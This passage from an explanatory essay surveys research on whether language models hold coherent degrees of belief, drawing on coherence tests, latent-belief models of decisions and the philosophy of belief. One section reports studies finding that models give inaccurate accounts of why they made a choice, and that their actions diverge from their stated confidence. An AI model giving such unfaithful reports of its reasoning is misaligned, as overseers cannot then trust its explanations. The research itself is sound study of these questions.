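Qwen rejected both the claim and its negation in 196 of the 480 pairs, judging by its token probabilities. The same bias appeared when Li and colleagues replaced "not X" with "either Y or Z", so the word "not" was not the only cause. The figures Qwen stated for the same questions were closer to coherent and tended to err in the opposite direction. At least some of the incoherence must therefore come from how the researchers read the probabilities.

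Randomness between runs can also make a model look incoherent. Imel and Jin (2026), in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, describe a model that reports 0.2 or 0.8, with equal chances, for both a claim and its negation. Its average reports, 0.5 and 0.5, are coherent, but the sum of a single pair differs from 1 by 0.3 on average. Randomness did not fully explain the incoherence in their own experiments. They tested three small open models in simulations where each agent updates its probability after seeing its neighbours' probabilities. For each request they wrote a mirror image, replacing the claim with its opposite and every probability p with 1 − p. One model, Qwen3-4B, gave pairs of answers that summed to 1.18 on average. In a more controlled test, with pairs such as "the token is red" and "the token is blue" where one had to be true, all three models gave probabilities that failed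 to sum to 1, and the discrepancies were two to ten times larger than the effect of a paraphrase.

Stronger models mostly pass such simple checks. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave seven recent models a harder one, based on the law of total probability. Suppose a report comes from a source that may be careful or careless. A model gives a probability of 0.6 that the source is careful. It also puts the chance that the report is true at 0.9 if the source is careful and 0.5 if it is careless. It should then give the report a probability of

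0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74

Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate conversation and compared each model's direct answer with the one calculated from its other answers. When the prompt gave every number needed, all the models were close to coherent. This is weak evidence that they have coherent beliefs, since a model that calculates each answer correctly will be coherent even without such beliefs. The gap between the direct and calculated answers was usually larger when the prompt used phrases such as "most sources are careful", or when the claim had several linked parts.

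Potash asked some questions in three wordings to separate instability from lasting incoherence. The table shows results in log-odds for four of the models. For probabilities near 50 per cent, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. The columns use different averages and samples, so the figures are best compared between models within each column.

| Model | Average gap | Gap that persisted across wordings | Variation between wordings |
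|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.50 |

GLM and Gemini had the same average gap between their direct answers and the calculated ones. GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging several answers would remove much of the problem, but Gemini's gaps persisted across wordings. The most coherent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, gave direct answers within 2 percentage points of the calculated ones on average.

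Coherence also applies to changes of mind. Under Bayes' theorem, someone who gives a claim even odds and then sees evidence that is twice as likely if the claim is true should raise its probability to 2/3. Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, compared several ways for models to update on new evidence. Some were nearly Bayesian, while others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. The rules of thumb often led to better results on later tasks than exact Bayesian calculation did. Because that calculation is only as good as the probabilities put into it, Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilities are partly wrong. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes’ Theorem?* found that, among models with only pretraining, larger and more capable ones followed the theorem more closely.

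### Poor reporting or no degree of belief

Incoherent answers can come from coherent degrees of belief. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, showed how after testing GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Llama 2 models, all long since superseded. They asked for the probabilities of 24 pairs of events, such as rainy and cold weather on a random day in England, and of combinations of each pair. They then added and subtracted the answers in ways that should give zero, for example:

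P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

The results deviated from zero in much the same pattern as people's do. Sums with equal numbers of plus and minus terms were near zero, and the deviation grew with each extra plus term.

One explanation, which psychologists first developed for people, is the Bayesian Sampler. It assumes a coherent hidden probability θ. The person, or model, draws N mental samples from it and combines them with a prior of strength β that favours neither answer. On average the report is

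report = [N / (N + 2β)] × θ + β / (N + 2β)

With N = 8 and β = 1, this is 0.8θ + 0.1, which pulls reports towards 0.5. Suppose three candidates have hidden probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 of winning an election. The reports will be 0.50, 0.34 and 0.26, which sum to 1.10. But the reported probability that the second candidate will lose is 0.66, so the reports for a claim and its negation still sum to 1. The simplest coherence test, which checks only that sum, would not detect the distortion. The distortion also cannot explain Qwen's token probabilities, which failed that test by a wide margin.

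The pattern Zhu and Griffiths found does not prove that there are hidden probabilities. They point out that someone who answered 0.5 to everything would show the same kind of deviations. That person might have no opinion about any of the events, and would also pass the test of whether the probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to 1.

People's probability judgments can be incoherent too, so incoherence alone can't rule out degrees of belief. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) uses the answers of 553 Americans who had judged, before the 2020 election, how likely Trump and Biden were to win various states. On average, the sum of a person's probabilities for the two candidates in a state differed from 1 by 0.248. In 58.5 per cent of judgments about two events both happening, people rated the combination as more likely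 than at least one of the events alone, which it can't be. Few would conclude that these people had no degree of confidence about the election.

GPT-5, answering as 553 people matched to the human participants on age, gender, education and home state, missed by 0.00004 on the first test and made the second mistake in 18.8 per cent of judgments. But it had access to its last seven questions and answers, and the six questions about single states came first. If it had already given Trump a 60 per cent chance in Ohio, it could subtract that from 100 to get Biden's. The human participants had also judged the two candidates in close succession, so the comparison isn't obviously unfair. Still, the near-perfect score on the first test may reflect subtraction more than a stable opinion about Ohio.

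Asking in separate conversations prevents this. But if each conversation's instance of the model has its own beliefs, the two answers come from different believers, each of whom might be coherent even if the answers conflict. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) therefore treats coherence within one conversation as a weaker hypothesis than coherence across independent conversations. Only the stronger hypothesis bears on whether a single set of probabilities underlies all of a model's answers.

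Perfect coherence is too strict a test of whether a model has degrees of belief. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) found exact coherence in at most 0.21 per cent of the pairs it measured for any model and subject, although modest adjustments were usually enough to make the figures coherent. This is weak evidence that the models have coherent degrees of belief but report them poorly, because some adjustments can make any figures coherent. Imel and Jin, for example, averaged each report with 1 minus the report for the opposite claim, so that reports of 0.70 and 0.48 become 0.61 and 0.39. This method makes any two numbers sum to 1, even random ones. To be evidence of a hidden degree of belief, the adjusted figures should also be better in some other way, such as accuracy. In the simulations, the averaged reports were more accurate than the two original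 wordings taken together, but by the final round they were more accurate than the better wording for only one of the three models.

A better sign of poor reporting would be a single correction that works across many questions. In the election example, subtracting 0.1 from each report and dividing by 0.8 recovers 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the same correction also made the model's answers about weather and football coherent, hidden degrees of belief would explain many answers with one assumption. They would explain very little if every question needed its own correction. Potash found that the persistent incoherence in models such as Gemini mostly varied from item to item, with only a small lean in one direction. This rules out a constant error that a researcher could subtract, but not a distortion whose size depends on the question.

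## Whether one hidden belief predicts many kinds of response

A model's stated probabilities, repeated answers and token probabilities can each suggest a different degree of belief in the same proposition. Smolin and Wilder treat every response as an imperfect sign of one hidden number. They estimate that number from some of the model's responses to a case and use it to predict the others. If the predictions are good, an observer can usefully describe the model as having a degree of belief.

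### Sixteen responses to each case

Smolin and Wilder (September 2026) tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's much more capable GPT-5.6 Terra, on 500 cases in each of three domains. Each case left one yes-or-no fact open.

In the medical cases, taken from a US national health survey, the model read a patient's profile, and the open fact was whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. The second domain was Werewolf, a game in which players with secret roles try to work out who the werewolves are. The model read everything one player could see, and the open fact was whether a particular other player was a werewolf. In the third domain, the model read the materials of a social science experiment with two conditions, and the open fact was whether the average answer would be higher in condition A than in B.

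The model responded to each case 16 times, in answer to 16 different prompts. The table shows them for a medical case.

| Kind of response | Prompts | What the model had to give |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 1 | A number from 0 to 1 |
| Choice of category | 2 | A rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and one of five ranges of probability |
| Plain decision | 1 | Whether to screen the patient |
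| Decision with a threshold | 4 | Whether to screen, if the rule is to screen when the probability of disease is at least 5, 10, 20 or 33.3 per cent |
| Bet | 4 | Whether to accept a bet that gains 19, 9, 4 or 2 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise |
| Decision with error costs | 4 | Whether to screen, if missing a sick patient is 19, 9, 4 or 2 times as costly as screening a healthy one |

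### From a hidden number to a decision

The hidden number, z, lies between 0 and 1 and stands for the model's degree of belief that the open fact is true. For each yes-or-no decision, Smolin and Wilder assume that

logit Pr(a = 1 | z) = α + β × logit(z)

Here a = 1 means taking the action that makes sense if the fact is true, such as screening the patient or accepting the bet. The logit of a probability p is the natural logarithm of its odds, p / (1 − p). α sets the model's general tendency to act, and β sets how sharply its choice depends on z. The model's effective threshold is the value of z at which it is equally likely to act or not, which occurs when logit(z) = −α/β.

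Smolin and Wilder require β to be positive, because a model that becomes more convinced that a patient is ill should become more willing to screen. If β could be negative, a higher z could count in favour of the disease in one prompt and against it in another, and the formula might fit well with a number that did not work like a belief. Wilder argues in a blog post that predictability alone is not enough, because any behaviour makes sense given sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences. To tie z to belief, Smolin and Wilder also assume that the stated probability equals z on average, which fixes the scale, and that the responses are independent of each other given z, so z has to account for everything the responses have in common.

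Take a model whose z is 0.4 for a patient, and offer it the bet that gains 2 points or loses 1. Its expected gain is

0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2

so it should accept. In general, a bet that gains r or loses 1 is worth taking when z is greater than 1/(r + 1), which is 1/3 when r is 2. The same model should also screen the patient when the rule sets the threshold at 33.3 per cent. If missing a sick patient costs 2 and screening a healthy one costs 1, not screening has an expected cost of 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, and screening has an expected cost of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so again it should screen. The three descriptions pose one decision problem, at least for someone who cares only about expected value.

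Real choices are noisier than this, so the formula gives a probability. The table shows the chance of accepting the bet for two invented values of β, with α set so that the effective threshold is 1/3.

| z | Chance of accepting if β = 1 | Chance of accepting if β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| 0.4 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.996 |

To predict a model's responses, Smolin and Wilder first estimated α and β for every decision prompt from one set of cases, separately for each model and domain. In new cases, they hid some of the responses and used the rest to work out which values of z were likely. Suppose z is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.4 for some patient, and a model with a β of 5 accepts the bet. The model would accept with probability 0.81 if z were 0.4 and 0.03 if z were 0.2, so the probability that z is 0.4 rises to 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.03), or about 0.96. The best forecast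 of the probability that the model will state for this patient is then 0.96 × 0.4 + 0.04 × 0.2, or about 0.39.

### How good the predictions were

In their main test, Smolin and Wilder predicted the 13 decisions from the three probability judgments, and the three judgments from the 13 decisions. They measured success by concordance, the chance that the predictions correctly rank two cases where the model responded differently. Guessing gives 0.5. For highly capable models, concordance was about 0.8 to 0.95, and the predictions accounted for roughly 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the responses being predicted. Less capable models scored much lower.

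These predictions relied on the model's responses to the same prompts in other cases. In a harder test, the researchers estimated one α and one β for all three framings (thresholds, bets and error costs), with the instructed threshold built into the formula. They fitted both parameters on two framings or two domains and predicted decisions in the third, or changed the framing and domain at once. Concordance for the most capable models was close to 1, and the predictions still accounted for about 60 to 80 per cent of the variation. The high concordance is a little less impressive than it looks, because in the main version of this test z came from the model's other decisions, and a 4-to-1 bet is nearly the same problem as a threshold of 20 per cent. But results were similar when z came from the probability judgments, except that predictions accounted for less of the variation when Werewolf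 was the new domain.

In the best models, the stated probability alone achieved over 90 per cent of the above-chance predictive performance of all the other responses together. For example, if the other responses together gave a concordance of 0.90 and the stated probability gave 0.87, the share would be 0.37/0.40, or about 92 per cent, since chance is 0.50. The share was considerably smaller for weak models. Concordance depends only on the order of the cases, so a model that always reported half of its degree of belief would score just as well. A stated probability can therefore be very informative about what a model will do even when the figure is wrong or fails the tests of coherence described earlier.

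### One belief with several thresholds

In the example above, a model that followed its instructions perfectly would have an effective threshold of 33.3 per cent in all three framings. GPT-5.6 Terra came close to the instructed thresholds. The thresholds of Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 4B were further off and depended on the framing. Models often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to take the equivalent action in another framing.

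A model might have an effective threshold of 33 per cent when the prompt states a rule and 50 per cent when it offers a bet. With a z of 0.4, the model would screen the patient but refuse the bet. A single z with two thresholds predicts both responses, though someone who saw only the responses might conclude that the model had contradictory beliefs, or none. Smolin and Wilder note that refusing the bet could even be reasonable for an agent that dislikes risk. They conclude that weaker models, too, can usefully be described as having degrees of belief, though not ones that they hold directly as probabilities.

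That conclusion makes the weaker models look more consistent than they are, because the main analysis fits a separate α and β for each decision prompt, and the formula can therefore absorb a good deal of inconsistency between framings. When all framings had to share the same α and β, predictions for weaker models became much worse. To predict such a model's responses, an observer must first see how it handles each kind of question, so the prediction relies less on the belief.

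### Whether the case description explains the fit

Each prompt contained the patient's whole profile and the model answered it separately, so one answer could not influence another. Whatever the answers share must therefore come from the profile and the model's weights. The shared pattern could still reflect a belief, because a belief about a patient is itself a way of responding to information about the patient. Testing for one means checking whether the answers depend on the profile through a single quantity, and whether that quantity works like a degree of belief.

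A model might instead have a separate habit for each type of prompt. It could raise its stated probability for older patients and recommend screening for those with high blood pressure, with no common estimate behind the two responses. A single hidden number would then miss some of the pattern. Smolin and Wilder allowed for this by giving each case two hidden numbers. In another check, they replaced the straight-line relationship in the formula with a more flexible curve. Neither change noticeably improved the predictions for any of the 27 combinations of model and domain. This is good evidence against habits that differ greatly. It is weaker evidence against small differences, because risk factors tend to occur together, so a rule based on age and a rule based on blood pressure would put many patients in the same order.

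Alternatively, a single quantity other than belief, such as how alarming the profile sounds, could predict all these responses. A model that reacted to alarming words would state higher probabilities, recommend more screening and accept more bets. Alarm is a weaker explanation for the thresholds. To match the instructions as GPT-5.6 Terra did, alarm would have to lead to action at a probability of about 33 per cent when the odds are 2 to 1 and about 5 per cent when they are 19 to 1. It is also unclear what would replace alarm when the model compares two versions of a survey.

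The models wrote out their reasoning before every answer, so a capable one could have estimated the probability afresh each time and then done the arithmetic. That would produce the observed pattern without any stored opinion about the patient. The estimate would still function as a belief within each answer, and the model would reach roughly the same estimate each time because it had the same information and the same weights. Theories of belief differ on whether that is enough for the model to have a belief.

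The number z might also reflect the patient more than the model, since any competent reader would rank many of these patients in the same way. One could test this by using the z estimated for one model to predict another model's responses. If it predicted them as well as the second model's own z, the method would mostly be measuring how any informed reader would see the case. This would not show that the models lack beliefs, because two doctors who agree about a patient each have a belief. But the best evidence that z reflects a particular model's belief would come from cases where the models disagree.

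Smolin and Wilder also checked whether the models' decisions contained information about the outcome that z lacked. This would happen if, for example, a model had the same z for 20 patients but mostly recommended screening for those who turned out to be ill. For highly capable models, this extra information averaged less than 5 per cent of its possible scale, which was based on how common the outcome was.

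All these results come from single decisions about yes-or-no facts, and nearly every prompt drew attention to the fact in question. No prompt was as indirect as the travel-planning task about Canberra. Smolin and Wilder leave longer tasks to future work. They also dropped cases in which any of the 16 responses was unreadable. This removed few cases for most models, but 37 per cent of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B.

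### Answers that follow a line of reasoning

The case description cannot explain differences between answers to the same case. To study these differences, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about a case without asking them for a number. They collected five separate pieces of reasoning for each of 30 cases per domain, then had the model continue from each piece five times and state a probability, which gave 750 probabilities for each model and domain.

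Two answers that followed the same reasoning were more alike than two that followed different reasoning, so the reasoning made a difference. It accounted for about half of the variation within a case. For example, a model might argue in one branch that Jamie's silence is suspicious and then state probabilities around 0.6, but in another branch find the silence innocent and state probabilities around 0.3.

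A second experiment tested whether decisions also followed the hidden belief. For each case, the researchers collected 20 pieces of reasoning and all 16 responses after each one. They then predicted decisions from probability judgments, and probability judgments from decisions, using responses that came after either the same piece of reasoning or a different one for the same case. Responses after different reasoning were still useful, which suggests that instances of a model tend to have similar beliefs. Responses after the same reasoning usually predicted better, sometimes by a large margin.

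In one respect, this is better evidence of a common belief than the main test, because the probabilities and decisions moved together while the case stayed the same. But all the later answers also share the text of the reasoning. If that text ends by calling Jamie a likely werewolf, the model may only be repeating the verdict in 16 forms. A person who rereads her own notes before answering is in a similar position, and we would normally say the notes had changed her mind. The experiment gives a reason to attribute some beliefs to the instance and others to the model, which bears on one of the open questions about who the speaker is.

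### When decisions depart from stated beliefs

Other studies have found much less agreement between models' statements and their actions. *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The researchers asked each model for the probability of an event, then told it the market's probability and had it bet up to $100 on either side. A model that gives an event a 70 per cent probability should bet on it if the market's probability is 45 per cent. No model bet in line with its own probability more than 79 per cent of the time, and in some versions of the test the GPT models bet against their own probabilities in most cases.

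The models could mostly handle the task. On a fair coin with the market at 25 or 75 per cent, all but Gemma 2 9B always bet on the right side. The models had not seen the market's figure when they stated their own, but learning from it would not explain bets that contradict their own estimates. A forecaster who moves from 70 per cent halfway towards a market figure of 45 ends up at 57.5, which still favours the same bet. However, the betting prompt that Pal and colleagues print contains a worked example, which combines the market's actual figure for the question, 45.4 per cent, with a hypothetical estimate ten points higher and recommends a bet on "Yes". A model that took this as a hint would bet on "Yes" whatever it had said before. The hint might also help to explain why its bets hardly changed between two versions of the task with different goals.

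In two further tests, the agreement was moderate. When models could look up the answers to trivia questions, they did so somewhat more often when their confidence was low. When a user told them an answer was wrong, they tended to defend answers they were more confident in. The results depended heavily on how the researchers measured confidence. On a scale where 1 means a model always defends confident answers more often than doubtful ones, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.04 when confidence came from token probabilities and 0.59 when it came from repeated answers. Pal and colleagues offer two explanations for the gaps they found and think both are partly right. The measures of confidence may be poor, or the models may have no fixed confidence that guides what they do. Llama's two scores support the first explanation, because its behaviour under challenge was the same in both calculations.

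*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* uses a test that requires no assumptions about a model's preferences. GPT-5 (with minimal and with high reasoning), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout each stated the probability that a patient had a condition, using four medical datasets. In separate conversations, they diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or declined to decide. If a stated probability includes all the model's information about the patient, adding the model's decision should not improve predictions of who is ill. All 16 combinations of model and dataset failed this test. Adding the decision reduced prediction error by about 15 per cent on average for Llama, and by about 5 or 6 per cent for the others.

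The study also tested whether models moved towards the right decisions as their stated probabilities rose. They clearly did in nine combinations. The result was compatible with this but less clear in six others, and Llama failed the test on children with fever. Even a model that passed both tests might be misreporting, for instance by always stating half its true degree of belief. The paper therefore describes a pass as a failure to falsify the report, not as proof that the model believes it.

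A wider gap appears when the decision is whether to answer at all. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, gave ten models a point for a correct answer, nothing for abstaining and a penalty of λ points for a wrong answer. A model with confidence c should answer only if

c ≥ λ / (1 + λ)

which is about 91 per cent when the penalty is 10. The models almost never abstained, even with penalties of up to 100. On Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult questions, GPT-5 nano's average stated confidence was 51 per cent, yet at penalties of 10 or more only 19 per cent of its decisions matched its confidence. Among all ten models, the figure ranged from 12 to 62 per cent. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

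These models could still have had the coherent beliefs that Smolin and Wilder describe, because the two studies tested different decisions. Screening a patient depends on a belief about the patient, while abstaining depends on a belief about whether the model's own answer is right. Abstaining also goes against a strong trained tendency to answer. Wang and colleagues improved the scores by applying the formula to each model's stated confidence. For GPT-5 nano, this removed nearly all of the average loss. The stated confidence therefore contained useful information that the model did not act on. Someone who defines belief by its influence on action could say that this information was not fully a belief.

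Some of the failures occur in the step from belief to action. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, separated that step from changes in the belief itself. They asked each of six small models five times for a probability based only on the evidence, then presented the same evidence with a decision to make and asked for the probability again. The models changed their probabilities when only the stakes had changed, and they also chose actions that did not fit the probabilities they had just stated. Training each model on its own original probabilities and the actions those probabilities implied made it much more coherent, including in subject areas and framings that the training had left out.

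So a model can have a usable estimate but no reliable way of acting on it. The training result also complicates the test of belief, because developers can train a model to keep its numbers steady and act in line with them, and high coherence may come from that training. This hardly matters to a dispositionalist, since people also learn to act on what they believe, but it matters more to someone who takes coherence as a sign of some further state behind it.

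### Reliable about beliefs, unreliable about reasons

A model's account of why it made a choice is less reliable than its account of how likely something is. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had models choose between two options, such as two drugs, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. After each choice, the model named the attribute that had mattered most. The researchers worked out from 400 practice problems how much weight each attribute carried, using a formula much like the one above:

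logit Pr(choose A) = β₀ + Σ (weight of attribute × A's advantage on it)

The table gives an invented example, with β₀ set to zero.

| Attribute | Weight | Advantage of drug A, in levels | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | 1.5 | +1 | +1.5 |
| Safety | 1.0 | −1 | −1.0 |
| Adherence | 0.5 | +2 | +1.0 |
| Durability | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 1.5, which gives A a probability of about 0.82. Efficacy is the main reason for choosing A, so if the model chooses A and names adherence, its stated reason does not match the main one.

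The formula predicted 80.4 per cent of choices on 100 new problems in each of three subjects, across four model families with two reasoning settings each. The attribute that models named as most important matched the formula's top attribute only 61.0 per cent of the time. The two rates are not directly comparable, because models chose between two options but named one of four attributes. Some mismatches also came from near ties, where it hardly matters which attribute comes first. In a related analysis, the mismatch rate was 42.0 per cent in the quarter of cases where the top attribute had the smallest lead, and 11.0 per cent in the quarter where it had the largest. Models did not name attributes at random. When the researchers replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of the packaging, models named the replacement in at most 0.3 per cent of cases.

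To find out which account was more accurate, Freedman and Toni took 314 cases where the two disagreed and removed one attribute from the problem. Removing the attribute that the formula had picked changed the model's choice in 59.2 per cent of cases, compared with 36.0 per cent for the attribute that the model had named. The attribute the model named often mattered to its choice, but usually less than the one the formula picked. The gap was smaller for some models. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5 mini's choices on policy problems matched the formula 89.0 per cent of the time, and its stated reasons matched it 85.2 per cent of the time.

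A model can do well at one task and badly at the other because they require different information. It only needs the patient's profile to say how likely the patient is to have kidney disease. If it forms that estimate the same way each time, its statement will match its decisions without its having to observe itself. To say why it chose drug A, however, it has to know what it would have chosen if the drugs had been equally effective, or equally easy to take. The prompt doesn't contain that information. Freedman and Toni had to compare hundreds of choices to recover it, while the model named its reason in the same line as a single choice. The model can always give a plausible reason by naming an attribute on which the chosen drug is better, and there will often be two or three.

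Similarly, the model that interviews job candidates for the employer might accurately state how likely each candidate is to do well but give the wrong reasons for its recommendations. To test those reasons, the employer could change one detail of an application at a time, such as the candidate's name or years of experience, and check whether the recommendation changes.

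## Whether a stable pattern of behaviour is enough for belief

Suppose a model passed every test described so far, naming Canberra as Australia's capital in every language and wording, taking the right bets and sending travellers to the right city. Interpretivists, and dispositionalists who look only at behaviour, think this would be enough for it to believe that Canberra is the capital. In their view, whether it used an internal sentence, an internal map or something stranger is only a question about how it came to behave that way.

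### Interpretivism and superficialism

People can often predict a chess computer's moves without knowing anything about its program, by assuming that it wants to win, knows where the pieces are and will choose a good move. Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance, and held that a thing has beliefs if people can predict its behaviour this way reliably and in enough detail.

In a passage that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote, Donald Davidson claims that a fully informed interpreter could learn everything there is to learn about what a speaker means and believes. The interpreter has to assume that the speaker is right about most things, because otherwise she could not begin to match the speaker's sentences with the world. The very small model named the right capital but put Canberra on the northern coast. By Davidson's standard, a few more mistakes like that would make it doubtful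 that the model had any beliefs about Canberra, even false ones.

Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, calls such views superficialism. Superficialists think that whether someone believes something depends entirely on surface facts, meaning those that are fairly easy to observe. Schwitzgebel compares beliefs to personality traits. An extravert's brain makes her outgoing, but being an extravert consists in acting and reacting like one. Anyone who did so just as robustly would be equally extraverted, whatever their brain was like.

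For Schwitzgebel, the surface pattern that makes up a belief includes feelings and judgements as well as behaviour. A woman who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous will say so if asked and refuse to wear them. She will also feel revulsion when she sees a pair and think less of a friend's taste for buying one. These tendencies hold only if nothing interferes. She could still have the belief and keep quiet to spare a friend's feelings, or wear the dungarees to put off an unwanted suitor.

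### The alien and "schmelief"

To show that inner architecture doesn't matter, Schwitzgebel imagines an alien whose architecture is as different from ours as possible. When it sees an advertisement for plaid dungarees, it recoils and exclaims a word in its own language that it regularly applies to things it finds ugly. It would never buy a pair, except perhaps as a joke, and it thinks less of anyone who does. It feels and reasons as a person who believes plaid dungarees are hideous would. Schwitzgebel expects most of us to say that the alien has this belief. We would deny the belief to a creature with an architecture just like ours but none of these tendencies.

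A critic could reply that the alien has something very like a belief, but that we should keep the word "belief" for states with our architecture. Schwitzgebel tests this proposal with an example. Trina believes that plaid dungarees are hideous. Jordan acts, feels and reasons exactly as she does, but has a different architecture, so we say that he "schmelieves" it. We would soon want a third word for what they have in common, and Schwitzgebel suggests "lululieve". It would be the most useful of the three, since we want to know what our friends will do, feel and infer, and the only one we could use for a new acquaintance whose architecture we hadn't examined. Schwitzgebel concludes that "lululieve" captures what we meant by "believe" all along, or should have meant.

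The second argument is better because it doesn't depend on a reaction to a strange case. But it assumes that Jordan matches Trina in every possible situation. We see only a sample of a real system's behaviour, and its architecture may be the best guide to what it will do in other situations. Schwitzgebel can accept this, since the architecture would then be evidence of the pattern and not part of the belief. In both arguments, the non-human or unusual believer also has the same experiences as an ordinary one, so the arguments support ignoring architecture but don't show that behaviour alone is enough.

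### Belief without the experience

Schwitzgebel includes experience because it is part of what we want to know when we ask what someone believes. A man might behave exactly like someone who hates plaid dungarees, but whenever he sees a pair, he secretly feels delight or experiences only the sound of a trumpet. Most people would hesitate to say that he finds them hideous. An entity with no experiences would match part of the usual pattern but lack another important part, so Schwitzgebel counts it as at best an in-between case.

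Whether a language model believes anything in this full sense therefore depends partly on whether it is conscious, which Schwitzgebel expects experts to dispute for a long time. People will still need to say what a model is likely to do. For this purpose Schwitzgebel introduces "belief*", which requires the behaviour and the patterns of inference but not the experience. Adapted to Canberra, Schwitzgebel's conditions for a language model are roughly these:

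- When someone asks directly, it consistently says that Canberra is the capital.
- It often says so, or something that fits, when this bears on other things it is writing.
- It rarely denies it, professes ignorance or denies an obvious consequence.
- It commonly draws the consequences when they matter, for instance that a visitor to the federal government should go to Canberra.
- These tendencies are fairly stable unless new evidence turns up against the claim.

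Schwitzgebel suspects that people will eventually drop the asterisk because it is hard to pronounce. The meaning of "belief" would then have changed, and the question of whether robots "really" believe things would come to seem like a philosopher's quibble.

Chalmers's quasi-belief avoids the dispute in a similar way. A system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour can be interpreted, by appropriate standards, as that of a believer. Interpretivists define belief itself this way, but Chalmers uses the definition only for his new term and leaves open whether models also have beliefs. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that the term covers too much. The early chatbot ELIZA could be said to quasi-desire to know more about the person typing, yet the difference between ELIZA and a modern model seems to be more than one of degree. Chalmers can accept this, because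 two systems with quasi-beliefs can differ greatly in other ways. ELIZA is also a poor candidate even judged by its behaviour, because a few keyword rules predict its replies better than any desire does.

### Saying that a model believes, and meaning it

Interpretationists who think a definition like Chalmers's is true of belief can say that models literally have beliefs. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, describe interpretationism as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. On this view, each belief need not correspond to a particular part of the system, and the system need not be conscious or even intelligent. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman take the same approach to the question of who is speaking.

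Lederman and Mahowald's main evidence comes from names. A photocopied "Shakespeare" refers to the poet because the person who wrote the original referred to him, and much of a model's text could inherit its meaning from human writing in a similar way. But suppose a model invents a board game at a user's request and calls it "Quorvane". Nobody had used that word for that game before, so the name can't have inherited its reference. If the model intended to name the game, that intention would explain the reference. A sceptic might reply that the name refers to the game only once the user starts calling it that, in which case the intention would be the user's.

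Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, also mean the attribution literally, but they refuse to start from a theory of belief. They begin with what anyone can observe when they ask ChatGPT for the capital of France:

1. ChatGPT understands the question and correctly answers that the capital is Paris.
2. If something can be relied on to get many different questions about a subject right, it has some knowledge of that subject.
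3. Anything that knows something also believes it.
4. So ChatGPT has beliefs.

A parallel chain of inferences leads from answering to acting, from acting to having intentions, and from intentions to goals. Cappelen and Dever think it is reasonable to rely on these links, as it is with people, whose minds we understand fairly well without examining their neurons. They don't claim that any of the links follows from the nature of belief or action. They conclude that the model is a "full-blown" cognitive agent, and argue at length that "ChatGPT understands questions" is neither loose talk nor pretence.

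The argument depends mainly on its first two steps. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, consider a similar argument from knowledge and find it too simple. We can learn from a dictionary, or from animal tracks in the snow, without supposing that the dictionary or the snow knows anything. Cappelen and Dever can reply that snow doesn't understand questions or correct itself when someone points out a mistake. That is a real difference, but the sceptic disputes whether it amounts to understanding. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue in the opposite direction that literal meaning requires certain intentions, which models can't plausibly have, so their outputs have no literal meaning. Both sides link answering to intentions, but we can't determine from ordinary usage whether models have intentions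 and answer questions, or do neither.

The table compares what each account implies about the sentence "The model believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia".

| Account | Is the sentence literally true? |
|---|---|
| Interpretationism, as Lederman and Mahowald define it | Yes, if the belief helps to explain the model's behaviour well |
| Schwitzgebel's full account | Only if the model also has the right experiences |
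| Belief* | Left open, but "believes*" is literally true if the model meets the conditions |
| Chalmers's quasi-belief | Left open, but "quasi-believes" is literally true if the behaviour can be interpreted that way |
| Cappelen and Dever | Yes, in the ordinary sense of the word |

### A machine that looks up every reply

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine to show that intelligent behaviour is not enough for intelligence. Its programmers have written out every sensible typed conversation of up to an hour. Each time a judge types a message, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far and prints the next line. It would converse as well as a person, but Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster. It is equally hard to accept that the machine believes Canberra is the capital of Australia, since it only looks up the line that follows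 the question.

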